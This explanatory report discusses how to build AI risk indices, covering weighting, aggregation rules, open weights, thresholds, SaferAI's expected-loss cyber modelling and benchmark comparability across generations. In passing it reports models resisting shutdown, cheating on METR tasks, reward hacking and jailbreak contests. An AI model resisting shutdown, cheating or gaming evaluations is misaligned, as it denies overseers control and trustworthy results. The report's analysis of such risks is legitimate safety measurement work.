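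The Institute converts the letters to numbers on the US grade scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains:

overall score = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) ÷ 6

Anthropic's score of 2.66 becomes a C+, although it is closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), so scores are evidently rounded down to the nearest grade.

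Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, however many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four in safety frameworks would make up 4.2% of that grade, and each of the ten in information sharing 1.7%. Nobody outside the panel can work out the actual weights, because individual grades are confidential. The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping the grading consistent.

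The existential safety domain covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Six of the nine companies get an F, and none does better than a D+. These grades lower every company's overall grade, but they vary only about half as much as the governance grades, so they have less effect on how the companies rank.

The Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, but the two ratings do not always agree. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the Institute gives Meta 1.32 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on explicit written commitments, while other ratings also count research and published test results. Google DeepMind often words its commitments with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

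Both organisations rate what companies do or promise, not the risk of their models. Stelling and colleagues score whether a policy contains a commitment, so a company could do well by setting a clear threshold for dangerous capability, even if the threshold was far too high. Companies may also break their promises. xAI's policy committed it to share test results in a model card, but it released Grok 4 without one. The Institute looks at a wider range of conduct and includes some benchmark results for models, but those results are only part of one of its six domains. Neither rating would show whether a company with a poor grade had models too weak to do much damage.

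## Combining safeguards and domains into one number

After the weights are agreed, the builder of an index still has to choose a formula for combining the scores. The formula determines how far a good score can make up for a bad one. The builder makes this choice within each domain, when combining capability with safeguards, and again across domains if the index is to have a single overall figure.

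### Multiplying capability by what gets past the safeguards

Under the invented rule from the earlier examples, capability × (1 − safety), a model with capability 40 and safety 50% has an index of 20. Its successor, with capability 80 and safety 75%, also has an index of 20, because capability doubled while the share that gets past the safeguards halved.

Multiplying makes sense because the index should be near zero when either factor is. A dangerous skill does little harm if nobody can get the model to use it, and a jailbreak is of little use if the model has no dangerous capabilities. Multiplying can also show that the less capable of two models is riskier. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five domains, but warned that this doesn't necessarily make it less risky to deploy. Under the rule,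 a model with a capability of 60 and a safety score of 50% has an index of 30, higher than the more capable successor's 20.

However, the tie depends on the safeguards. Without them, the two indices would be 40 and 80. Adaptive jailbreaks cost V4 Pro roughly 40 to 65 points of safety, and guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3. Changes of that size would affect the invented successor as follows, using the smaller loss:

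| Conditions | Safety | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | 75% | 20 |
| Adaptive attack that costs 40 points | 35% | 52 |
| Same attack, with guardrails that restore 18.2 points | 53.2% | 37 |
| Same attack, with guardrails that restore 47.3 points | 82.3% | 14 |
| No safeguards at all | 0% | 80 |

Concordia AI's summary doesn't give V4 Pro's safety scores before the attacks, but the rule still sets a minimum for how much the attacks raised the index. A score that fell by 65 points must have started at 65 or higher, so at most 35% got past the safeguards beforehand. Adding 65 points to that share multiplies the index by at least 100 ÷ 35, or about 2.9. A fall of 40 points multiplies it by at least 1.7. Guardrails then cut the index under attack by at least 18% in the domain where they helped least, and by at least 47% in biology, where they helped most. They restored at most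 47.3 points, so they can't have fully reversed the 65-point fall.

A single safety score also hides differences between attackers. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In one set of its figures, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up early, but the 2.8% average still describes neither group well. For severe harms, the skilled attackers probably matter most.

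The UK AI Security Institute instead measures how much expert effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. This is arguably a better guide to how well the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker, but a formula that needs a percentage can't use a figure in hours.

For loss of control, nobody needs to get past a safeguard, so the formula's second factor would have to be the chance that the model attempts something harmful on its own. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to replicate itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods, but often resisted shutdown when it had no guardrails. Multiplying a low capability by a high tendency gives a modest index, which seems reasonable for now. But the index would rise quickly if the next version were more capable and had the same tendency, so the index's builder should publish the tendency separately.

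### Why open weights need their own figure

Downloaded copies of a model run without the company's filters, and a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 takes account of this. According to *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model through its website or API and whether to release the weights. It also plans to switch off its online service's protections when it tests models that it might release for download.

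An index could make the same distinction by giving an open-weight model two figures, one for the company's hosted service and one for downloaded copies. For the invented successor under attack, the hosted figure would be between 14 and 37, depending on how well the guardrails worked. The figure for downloaded copies would be 52 if users left the model unchanged and would approach 80 if they retrained it to remove its refusals. Averaging the hosted and downloaded figures would be misleading, because a person who wants to cause harm can choose whichever version is easier to misuse.

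Even the index of a closed model may be reassuring only temporarily. Citing external data, the UK AI Security Institute reported that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months. If that lag persists, people will be able to download a similarly capable model within a year, whatever safeguards the closed one has.

### Averages and lopsided risk

Suppose model P has a risk index of 90 for cyber and 10 for biology, while model Q has 50 for both. The index's builder wants a single figure for each model and weights the domains equally.

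| Rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 90 | 50 |
| Root mean square | 64 | 50 |
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 30 | 50 |

P is clearly riskier under the first rule and clearly safer under the last. The four rules are versions of one formula, the power mean:

overall risk = ((cyberᵏ + biologyᵏ) ÷ 2)^(1/k)

Setting k to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to 2 gives the root mean square. As k approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as k grows very large, it approaches the maximum. The builder's choice of k sets the compensability of the index, because it determines how many biology points make up for one cyber point:

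exchange rate = (cyber ÷ biology)^(k − 1)

For P, one cyber point counts as much as nine biology points when k is 2, one when k is 1, and only a ninth of a point under the geometric mean. Under the geometric mean, a one-point change therefore affects P's overall figure least in the domain where P is most dangerous.

The UN's Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a country could no longer fully make up for poor schooling with high incomes. The geometric mean lowers the overall score of a country with uneven results, which is a penalty because high scores on that index are good. On a risk index, where high scores are bad, the same effect makes an uneven model look safer, which is the opposite of what people usually want from a geometric mean. In the extreme case, a model with 90 for cyber and 0 for biology would have an overall risk of zero.

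A builder can correct this by reversing the scales before taking the mean. P's distances from the maximum risk of 100 are 10 and 90, and their geometric mean is 30, so P's overall risk becomes 100 − 30 = 70. Q's stays at 50. But this requires a meaningful maximum for each scale, and it loses the geometric mean's main advantage, that its rankings don't depend on the units.

The arithmetic mean is right to rate P and Q as equally risky if each score is proportional to expected harm, because the harms then add up. The tie is wrong if harm grows faster than the score. If harm grew with the square of the score, for example, the root mean square would rank the models correctly. Builders have to guess which k to use, because nobody has established how harm relates to the scores of any published index.

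Lopsided models occur in practice. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that loss-of-control risk rose sharply in xAI's Grok models and biological risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan models. If one of four domain indices rises by 40 points and the others stay the same, their arithmetic mean rises by only 10.

The maximum would show the full increase if that domain was already the highest. But it would give a model with 90 in one domain and 10 in the others the same figure as a model with 90 in all of them. A developer could also make a model safer in three domains without changing its overall figure.

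Measurement error also raises the maximum. If a model's true risk is 50 in every domain, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5, the highest of two measurements will average about 53, of four about 55 and of eight about 57. An index that took the maximum would therefore tend to rise whenever the builder added a domain, even if the new domain was no more dangerous than the old ones.

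### Counting wins instead of points

A builder can also compare models two at a time, adding up the weights of the domains in which each is riskier. The final ranking is the one that agrees with the largest weighted total of these comparisons. Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo, who work on the statistics of country indices, have argued for a non-compensatory ranking of this kind. Because a weight expresses only how important a domain is, the builder doesn't need to decide how many points in one domain equal a point in another, or even use a common scale.

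In return, the builder gives up information about the size of every gap. P and Q tie because each is riskier in one domain. They would still tie if Q's cyber risk were 89, although Q would then be nearly as dangerous as P in cyber and much more dangerous in biology. A one-point difference, which may be noise, counts as much as a 40-point difference.

Counting wins can also produce a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from a set of logic questions, on which three older language models ranked as follows:

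| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Shortness of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Munda and Nardo's method doesn't produce a single ranking here, because three rankings tie, each agreeing with five of the nine comparisons. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

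These problems are an example of a general result in the theory of voting. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to AI, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. If there are at least three tasks and three models, no method that uses only rankings can do all of the following:

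- produce a ranking for every possible combination of results
- put one model above another whenever it is ahead on every task
- avoid letting a single task always decide the order
- rank any two models without being affected by how other models did

Many AI benchmarks fail the last condition because they rank models by win rate, the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. A new model can therefore reorder the existing ones, as model W did with X and Y in the normalisation example.

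Zhang and Hardt then tested how serious the problem is on 18 existing benchmarks. They measured diversity, the extent to which tasks rank the models differently, as

W = 1 − 12Σ ÷ (n²(m³ − m))

where n is the number of tasks and m is the number of models. To get Σ, they added up each model's ranks across the tasks, took the difference between each total and the average total, squared the differences and added them together. W is 0 if all tasks give the same ranking. In the example with GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, every model's ranks add up to 6, so Σ is 0 and W is 1, the highest possible diversity.

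They also measured sensitivity, which is how much an alteration that shouldn't matter can change the final ranking. For the eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they added weaker models. For the seven that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. In principle, this keeps the models in the same order on that task but brings their scores closer together, which has the same effect on the average as giving the task a lower weight. They used a computer search to find the alterations that changed the final ranking the most.

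The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Among those that average scores, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs whose order could be reversed. The search reversed 12% of pairs on SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, and 54% on the OpenLLM leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82. The correlation was weaker for win-rate benchmarks, at 0.61.

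Zhang and Hardt observed this trade-off but did not prove that every benchmark must follow it. The search was also severe, because it could leave as little as 1% of a task's original answers in place. But OpenLLM was unstable even when every task kept at least half of its answers, with one model moving by 45% of the greatest possible distance.

None of the 18 benchmarks was a composite risk index, but the finding is a problem for anyone building one. The domains in a risk index are supposed to measure different dangers. One domain would be enough to produce the ranking if they all ranked models in the same order, but if their rankings differ, small and defensible changes to the index are likely to reorder the models.

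Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic, because Arrow's theorem covers methods that must work for every conceivable combination of rankings, and real benchmarks don't produce every combination. One helpful pattern is "single-peaked" rankings, where the builder can arrange the models along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With three models, the builder can test for this by checking whether at least one model never comes last. In the example above, each model comes last once, so the rankings are not single-peaked.

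When the rankings have this pattern, counting wins produces no circles (apart from ties), and adding another model that fits the pattern doesn't reorder the existing ones. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures on MMLU, and in 1,426 (41%) the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. The measures covered performance and efficiency, so the share could be quite different for risk domains. A builder could easily run the same check on its own domain rankings before publishing an overall one.

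### Thresholds

Developers generally don't combine domains when they decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. METR lists nine companies whose safety policies contain capability thresholds, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Under such a policy, a model faces restrictions if it reaches the threshold in any one domain. For numerical scores, this is the same as taking the maximum after dividing each score by its own threshold:

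restrict if the largest value of (score ÷ threshold) is at least 1

Because each domain has its own limit, a company doesn't have to decide how many cyber points equal one biology point. A good result in one domain also can't offset a bad one in another. For example, no biology result could have cancelled the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level, and the company restricted access to its full cyber capabilities.

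Exame reports that DeepSeek, under a new policy, will also place models in one of three levels according to their capabilities in each risk area, because a model can trail the leaders overall and still be dangerous at a particular task.

Thresholds are useful for deciding when to act but a poor way to report a trend, because they lose most of the information about how risky a model is. If the limit is 80 in each of four domains, a model that scores 79 in all four faces no restrictions, while a model that scores 81 in one and 10 in the others is restricted. A model family could also climb from 20 to 79 over several generations without any change in its status.

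They also work only if they are clear and the company respects them. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published by the Future of Life Institute, urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and to restore the pause commitments it has weakened. It also asks OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the company's Safety Advisory Group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that new laws increasingly use companies' own safety policies to hold them to account, even though many parts of those policies are missing or too vague. A composite index has an advantage here because its builder cannot grant exceptions without changing a published number.

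### Profiles

The UK AI Security Institute, which reports each domain separately, uses different units for different skills. It measures cyber skill partly by the length of the tasks that models can complete, which rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. For scientific knowledge, it compares models with experts, who scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. It marks written laboratory protocols out of ten, and a protocol that scores below five lacks something essential. Converting these measures to one scale would bring back the problems of normalisation.

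A profile can also show differences within a domain. The Institute found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design the whole plasmid. In another test, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit when novices did the practical work. A reader who sees both results can conclude that AI may help much more with planning an experiment than with carrying it out, a difference that a single biology score would hide.

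However, the Institute's lines track the best result so far, so a reader cannot tell whether any single model has all of these skills. That would matter for an attack that needed several of them.

Gray Swan does publish a profile for each model. It sorts its tests into four catastrophic risk areas and five general ones, such as bias and data protection, and gives a separate failure rate for each test. These are three of its November 2026 results for three models:

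| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse safeguards | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Biological misuse safeguards | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Reward hacking | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

Astra has the lowest failure rate on all three tests and Neon the highest. The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the maximum and a count of wins all give the same ranking, so a reader doesn't need to choose between them. (The gaps between Astra and Sol are small, and the rates leave out capability.)

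The more domains an index covers, the less likely it is that one of two models will be safer in all of them. If the two models' results were independent across n domains, the chance would be 1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is one in two for two domains, one in eight for four and one in 256 for nine. Real results are correlated, so the chance is higher than that, but in many pairs each model will still be safer in some domains. A reader choosing between them must then weigh the domains privately, and nobody else can check the weights.

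## Estimating harm in a common unit

The main alternative to scoring is to estimate harm in a common unit, such as deaths or dollars a year. Researchers estimate how much a model with given test results would change the frequency of harmful events and the damage they do. If cyber risk and biological risk are in the same unit, a reader can compare them directly and add them together without anyone having to choose weights.

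The quantity they calculate is the expected annual loss, the average yearly cost over a long run of years:

expected annual loss = sum over all scenarios of (attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × loss per success)

Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $1.5 million. Only the extra $500,000 counts as risk from AI, since the other $1 million would be lost without it.

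Regulators have started to ask for such estimates. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk modelling by "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what those methods are. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, whose method the paper discusses, so it isn't an independent review, although it is fairly critical.

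### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, which also rates companies' safety policies, described its general approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Murray, Quarks and colleagues then applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

Murray and colleagues start by choosing nine scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from amateurs diverting a company's invoice payments to a state stealing secrets. The researchers left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine are not a fair sample of all cybercrime.

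Each scenario then needs four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. To estimate the probability, they split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that the previous step succeeded". If an attack has six steps and each has a 65% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 7.5% of the time. At 75% per step, it succeeds 17.8% of the time. A small increase at every step can therefore greatly raise the estimated chance of a successful attack, whether the increase reflects real help from a model or an expert's overestimates.

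Murray and colleagues first estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases. To link these estimates to test results, they considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks and kept CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They rank the tasks by difficulty and describe an AI model by the hardest task it can solve.

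Experts supply the link by estimating, for each step, the attackers' chance of success if they had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They also estimate how many attackers there would be and how much damage each attack would do. With ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, each expert makes 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again.

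Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The process takes weeks or months, so the experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five fictional experts.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks an expert, draws a value for every input from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. The results of thousands of runs form a distribution of possible annual losses.

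### The ransomware estimate

For ransomware against smaller firms, the estimate without AI is

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This calculation multiplies the best estimates together, without the simulation. The damage per attack is about $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, since roughly 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Murray and colleagues put the 5th and 95th percentiles for recovery costs at $0.3 million and $1.5 million. Varying recovery costs across that range, with every other input at its best estimate, gives an annual loss between about $60 million and $213 million.

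They also checked whether the figures were plausible. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the members of these ten groups, victims would pay about $600 million a year in total. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is reassuring, but this comparison tests only the estimate without AI.

There is no similar check for the estimates with AI. These are some of the simulated experts' estimates for the same scenario, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile in brackets:

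| Input | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every task in both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 70% (45% to 86%) | 71% (46% to 89%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |

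The high estimate for the number of groups in late 2025 is about 16 times the low one, and the annual loss is proportional to this number. Better AI raises the most likely number from 12 to 18, which is a small change compared with the range at either level of AI capability. The scale also ends at the hardest task, so the estimates are the same for any two AI models that both solve every task.

The human experts predicted much larger increases in the total loss than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

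In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time could slow skilled attackers down, but Murray and colleagues also suspect an artefact. For quantities, they use a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

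Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 10, but could be as low as 4 or as high as 100. The mean is 24. If a simulated expert also considers 10 most likely but gives a range of 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10. The expected loss falls by more than half because the expert was more confident, even though AI made no difference to the most likely value.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

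### When one guess decides the total

Harm from cybercrime is easier to estimate because cybercrime happens all the time. The calculation changes when an index adds a domain in which the disaster has never happened. In an invented example, ten cyber events a year cost $50 million each, for an expected annual loss of $500 million. A biological catastrophe in the same example would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, for an expected annual loss of $1 billion.

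| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Biological loss | Cyber loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $10.5 billion |

If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the total is seven times as high as the middle estimate. Doubling the number of cyber events would raise the middle estimate by only a third. The total therefore depends mostly on the input people know least about, so years of research on cybercrime would hardly improve the estimate.

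Waiting for evidence doesn't help much either. The probability of 50 years without a catastrophe is 99.5% if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 and 95.1% if it is 1 in 1,000, so 50 such years would barely favour the lower figure. A catastrophe-free period would have to last more than 2,500 years to be ten times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one, and the yearly chance would have to stay constant throughout.

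It may be easier to estimate how much a disaster would cost than how often to expect one. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could probably produce useful figures for the damage in a given scenario, but its expected frequency would still be a matter of judgement.

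If some harms are deaths and others are financial, a common unit also requires an exchange rate between lives and dollars. At $10 million a life, a million deaths account for the whole $10 trillion in the example. At $2 million a life, they come to $2 trillion, and the expected biological loss falls below the cyber loss. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only economic damage, although they note that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Treating those two thresholds as equivalent, which is not the law's purpose, would value a life at $20 million.

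### Disagreements over the method

The estimates depend on experts being able to say what a benchmark result means for a real attack. Some of the pairings are awkward. Murray and colleagues tied ransom size to CyBench because its cryptography puzzles indicate how well attackers could encrypt files, but they acknowledged that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without it, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

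In replies to comments on a post about the work, Jakub Krys of SaferAI said that experts themselves had complained that some tasks had little to do with the step in question. He said the reliance on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and that SaferAI was working on adding incident reports and tests on simulated networks.

Murray and colleagues would prefer trials that compare attackers with and without AI. They ask experts instead because such trials are expensive, cannot realistically include a state's best hackers and cannot test models that don't exist yet. These are fair reasons to ask experts, but they don't show that the experts' estimates are accurate. Experts and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed in Hong and colleagues' biology trial.

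One commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that breaking an attack into steps was worthwhile and suggested asking experts directly for the total annual damage. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will take it up, and if losses grow, firms will spend more on defence. An expert estimating the total can allow for both effects, while a formula that multiplies separate estimates does not. The commenter added that if experts agree on every step but disagree on the total, using the formula hides their disagreement.

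Krys replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question leads each expert to imagine a different scenario. Breaking the attack into steps also shows where AI helps most, so defenders know where to spend money. He cited studies that favour the narrow approach but acknowledged that they were old and might not apply. He agreed that assuming fixed behaviour was probably the method's biggest drawback, and hoped to collect both kinds of estimate and compare them. Until someone makes that comparison, the commenter has the stronger argument about the size of the total, while SaferAI has the stronger argument about where the risk comes from.

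The inputs may also move together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI triples both the number of attacks and their success rate, and a 50% chance that it changes neither. Losses then have a 50% chance of rising ninefold, and the average rise is fivefold. Treating the two inputs as independent gives a 25% chance of a ninefold rise and an average rise of fourfold. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by drawing all the inputs in a run from the same expert and tying them to benchmark results, but Krys still lists independence as a limiting assumption. Estimating how the inputs are related would take a lot of work, because ten inputs form 45 pairs.

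*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a model that, according to Jackson and colleagues, includes defences and estimates the probability that a threat crosses a limit, rather than following one attack from start to finish. It uses a Bayesian network, as SaferAI does, but with a more complex structure. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes in which every variable needs a probability for each combination of its direct causes' values. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, which is more than any panel of experts could estimate with care.

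Workshop participants doubted that more detail was worth having when the data are so poor. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy, and that relying heavily on experts moves the uncertainty into subjective judgement. Using a language model as the expert adds another problem, because the estimates of danger then come from the same kind of system that is being assessed.

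Loss of control is even harder to estimate, because it has no base rate and no agreed list of steps like the one for cyberattacks. Krys said SaferAI was taking a very different, more qualitative approach to it. That is sensible, but it means the method cannot yet produce a total for all the domains that risk indices cover. An index builder who adds up the other domains implicitly counts loss of control as zero. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about missing scenarios in general, and suggest that many current estimates are lower bounds.

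Even a correct expected loss can mislead, because a steady cost and a rare disaster can have the same one. Cyberattacks that cost $500 million every year have the same expected loss as a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Companies and insurers can plan for the regular attacks, but probably nobody could pay for the catastrophe.

Murray and colleagues accept this objection. They think the damage per attack probably includes rare, enormous losses that experts are bad at estimating, and suggest modelling these separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount. This probability cannot be calculated from their current results, because the distribution shows how unsure the experts are about average annual losses and contains little information about how much losses vary from year to year.

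### When the method can replace an index

Expected loss can replace an index where harmful events are frequent, people record what they cost, and researchers can compare predictions with what happens. Fraud and ordinary ransomware come closest to meeting these conditions. Jackson and colleagues give flood insurance as a model, since insurers can check their predictions against records of past floods. Even for cybercrime, the records rarely show whether the attacker used AI, so researchers would also need trials to measure how much AI helps attackers.

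The method would also have to account for safeguards before it could rank AI models. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to a model's abilities, so two models with the same benchmark results get the same expected loss, even if one refuses nearly every harmful request and the other refuses none. They suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. This is close to the rule of capability × (1 − safety), and in both cases that probability is hard to measure.

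Some decisions need less precise estimates than others. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still show the same one of three protective measures to be the most effective. A security team could act on that result. But a regulator setting a limit on acceptable risk needs a cautious upper estimate, which these methods cannot yet provide.

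For biological catastrophes and loss of control, the method mostly moves the judgement from the weights to the probabilities. This is an improvement in one respect, because experts can use evidence to dispute an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but not a 25% weight on biology, which makes no prediction. The total would still be no more objective than a weighted index, though expressing it in dollars may make it seem more objective. Index builders should at least publish each domain's loss separately and show how the total changes across the plausible range of each probability.

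SaferAI defends publishing rough numbers by citing a precedent from nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to calculate the probability of a severe reactor accident. Critics attacked its figures, and the US regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had also found that small failures contributed more to the danger than the huge ones regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with small failures. This precedent supports using such models to find weak points, but it gives less support to their totals, because engineers could measure how often pumps and valves fail and nobody has comparable records for AI.

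## Comparing models of different generations

Whether an index measures risk in points or in dollars, its trend is informative only if equal results mean the same thing for old and new models. Statisticians call this condition measurement invariance. A test meets it if two models with the same true level of whatever it measures have the same expected score, whichever generation they belong to:

E(score | true level, old generation) = E(score | true level, new generation)

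An inaccurate test can still measure change correctly if its error stays constant. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy shows how much weight someone has gained, but if the error began last month, the scale shows two kilograms of gain that never happened.

Nobody can observe a model's true level, so index builders can't check the equation directly. But they can look for changes in the test, the testing conditions or how models respond, and estimate how much each could have changed the scores.

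### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. For example, the best score on the software exploitation test in Concordia AI's first report was 91.7 out of 100, so the next year's rise can't exceed 8.3 points, however much models improve. An index that included this test would show cyber risk levelling off only because scores were already near the maximum.

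The practical maximum may also be below 100. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95, and a score of 99 would be a reason to suspect that the model had access to the key.

METR avoids a fixed maximum by measuring time. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR estimates this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. But METR has a limited number of long tasks. Once a model completes most of them, the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest task, where there are no results to check it against. In May 2026 METR called its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had.

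### Revised calculations and leaked questions

In March 2026 METR corrected its calculation, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At the full 20%, a five-hour horizon becomes a four-hour one, although the model is the same. If horizons double every four months, that is worth between five and six weeks of progress:

log₂(5 ÷ 4) × 4 months ≈ 1.3 months

The correction hardly matters for a trend over several years, but it could determine whether the last two generations show an acceleration. An index builder who took one model's horizon from a table made before the correction and its successor's from a table made afterwards would understate the growth between them. The remedy is to recalculate every model's horizon whenever the method changes and to keep the old series available.

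The scoring rule can matter far more. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings, which at the same pace would be a year and a half of progress. The two higher figures are also well beyond 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considers its estimates reliable. Only the newest models cheat often enough for the rule to matter, so a builder could apply one rule to every generation and still get a trend that depends almost entirely on which rule was chosen.

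Leaked questions usually make newer models look better, since the questions have been public for longer by the time companies train them. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that frontier models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, during training. The size of the effect depends on how much a model remembers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a random 10% of them. Its expected score is

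10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64

If its successor is no more skilled but has memorised 30% of the questions, the expected score is 30 + 0.7 × 60 = 72. The index would rise by eight points between these two models without any improvement in skill.

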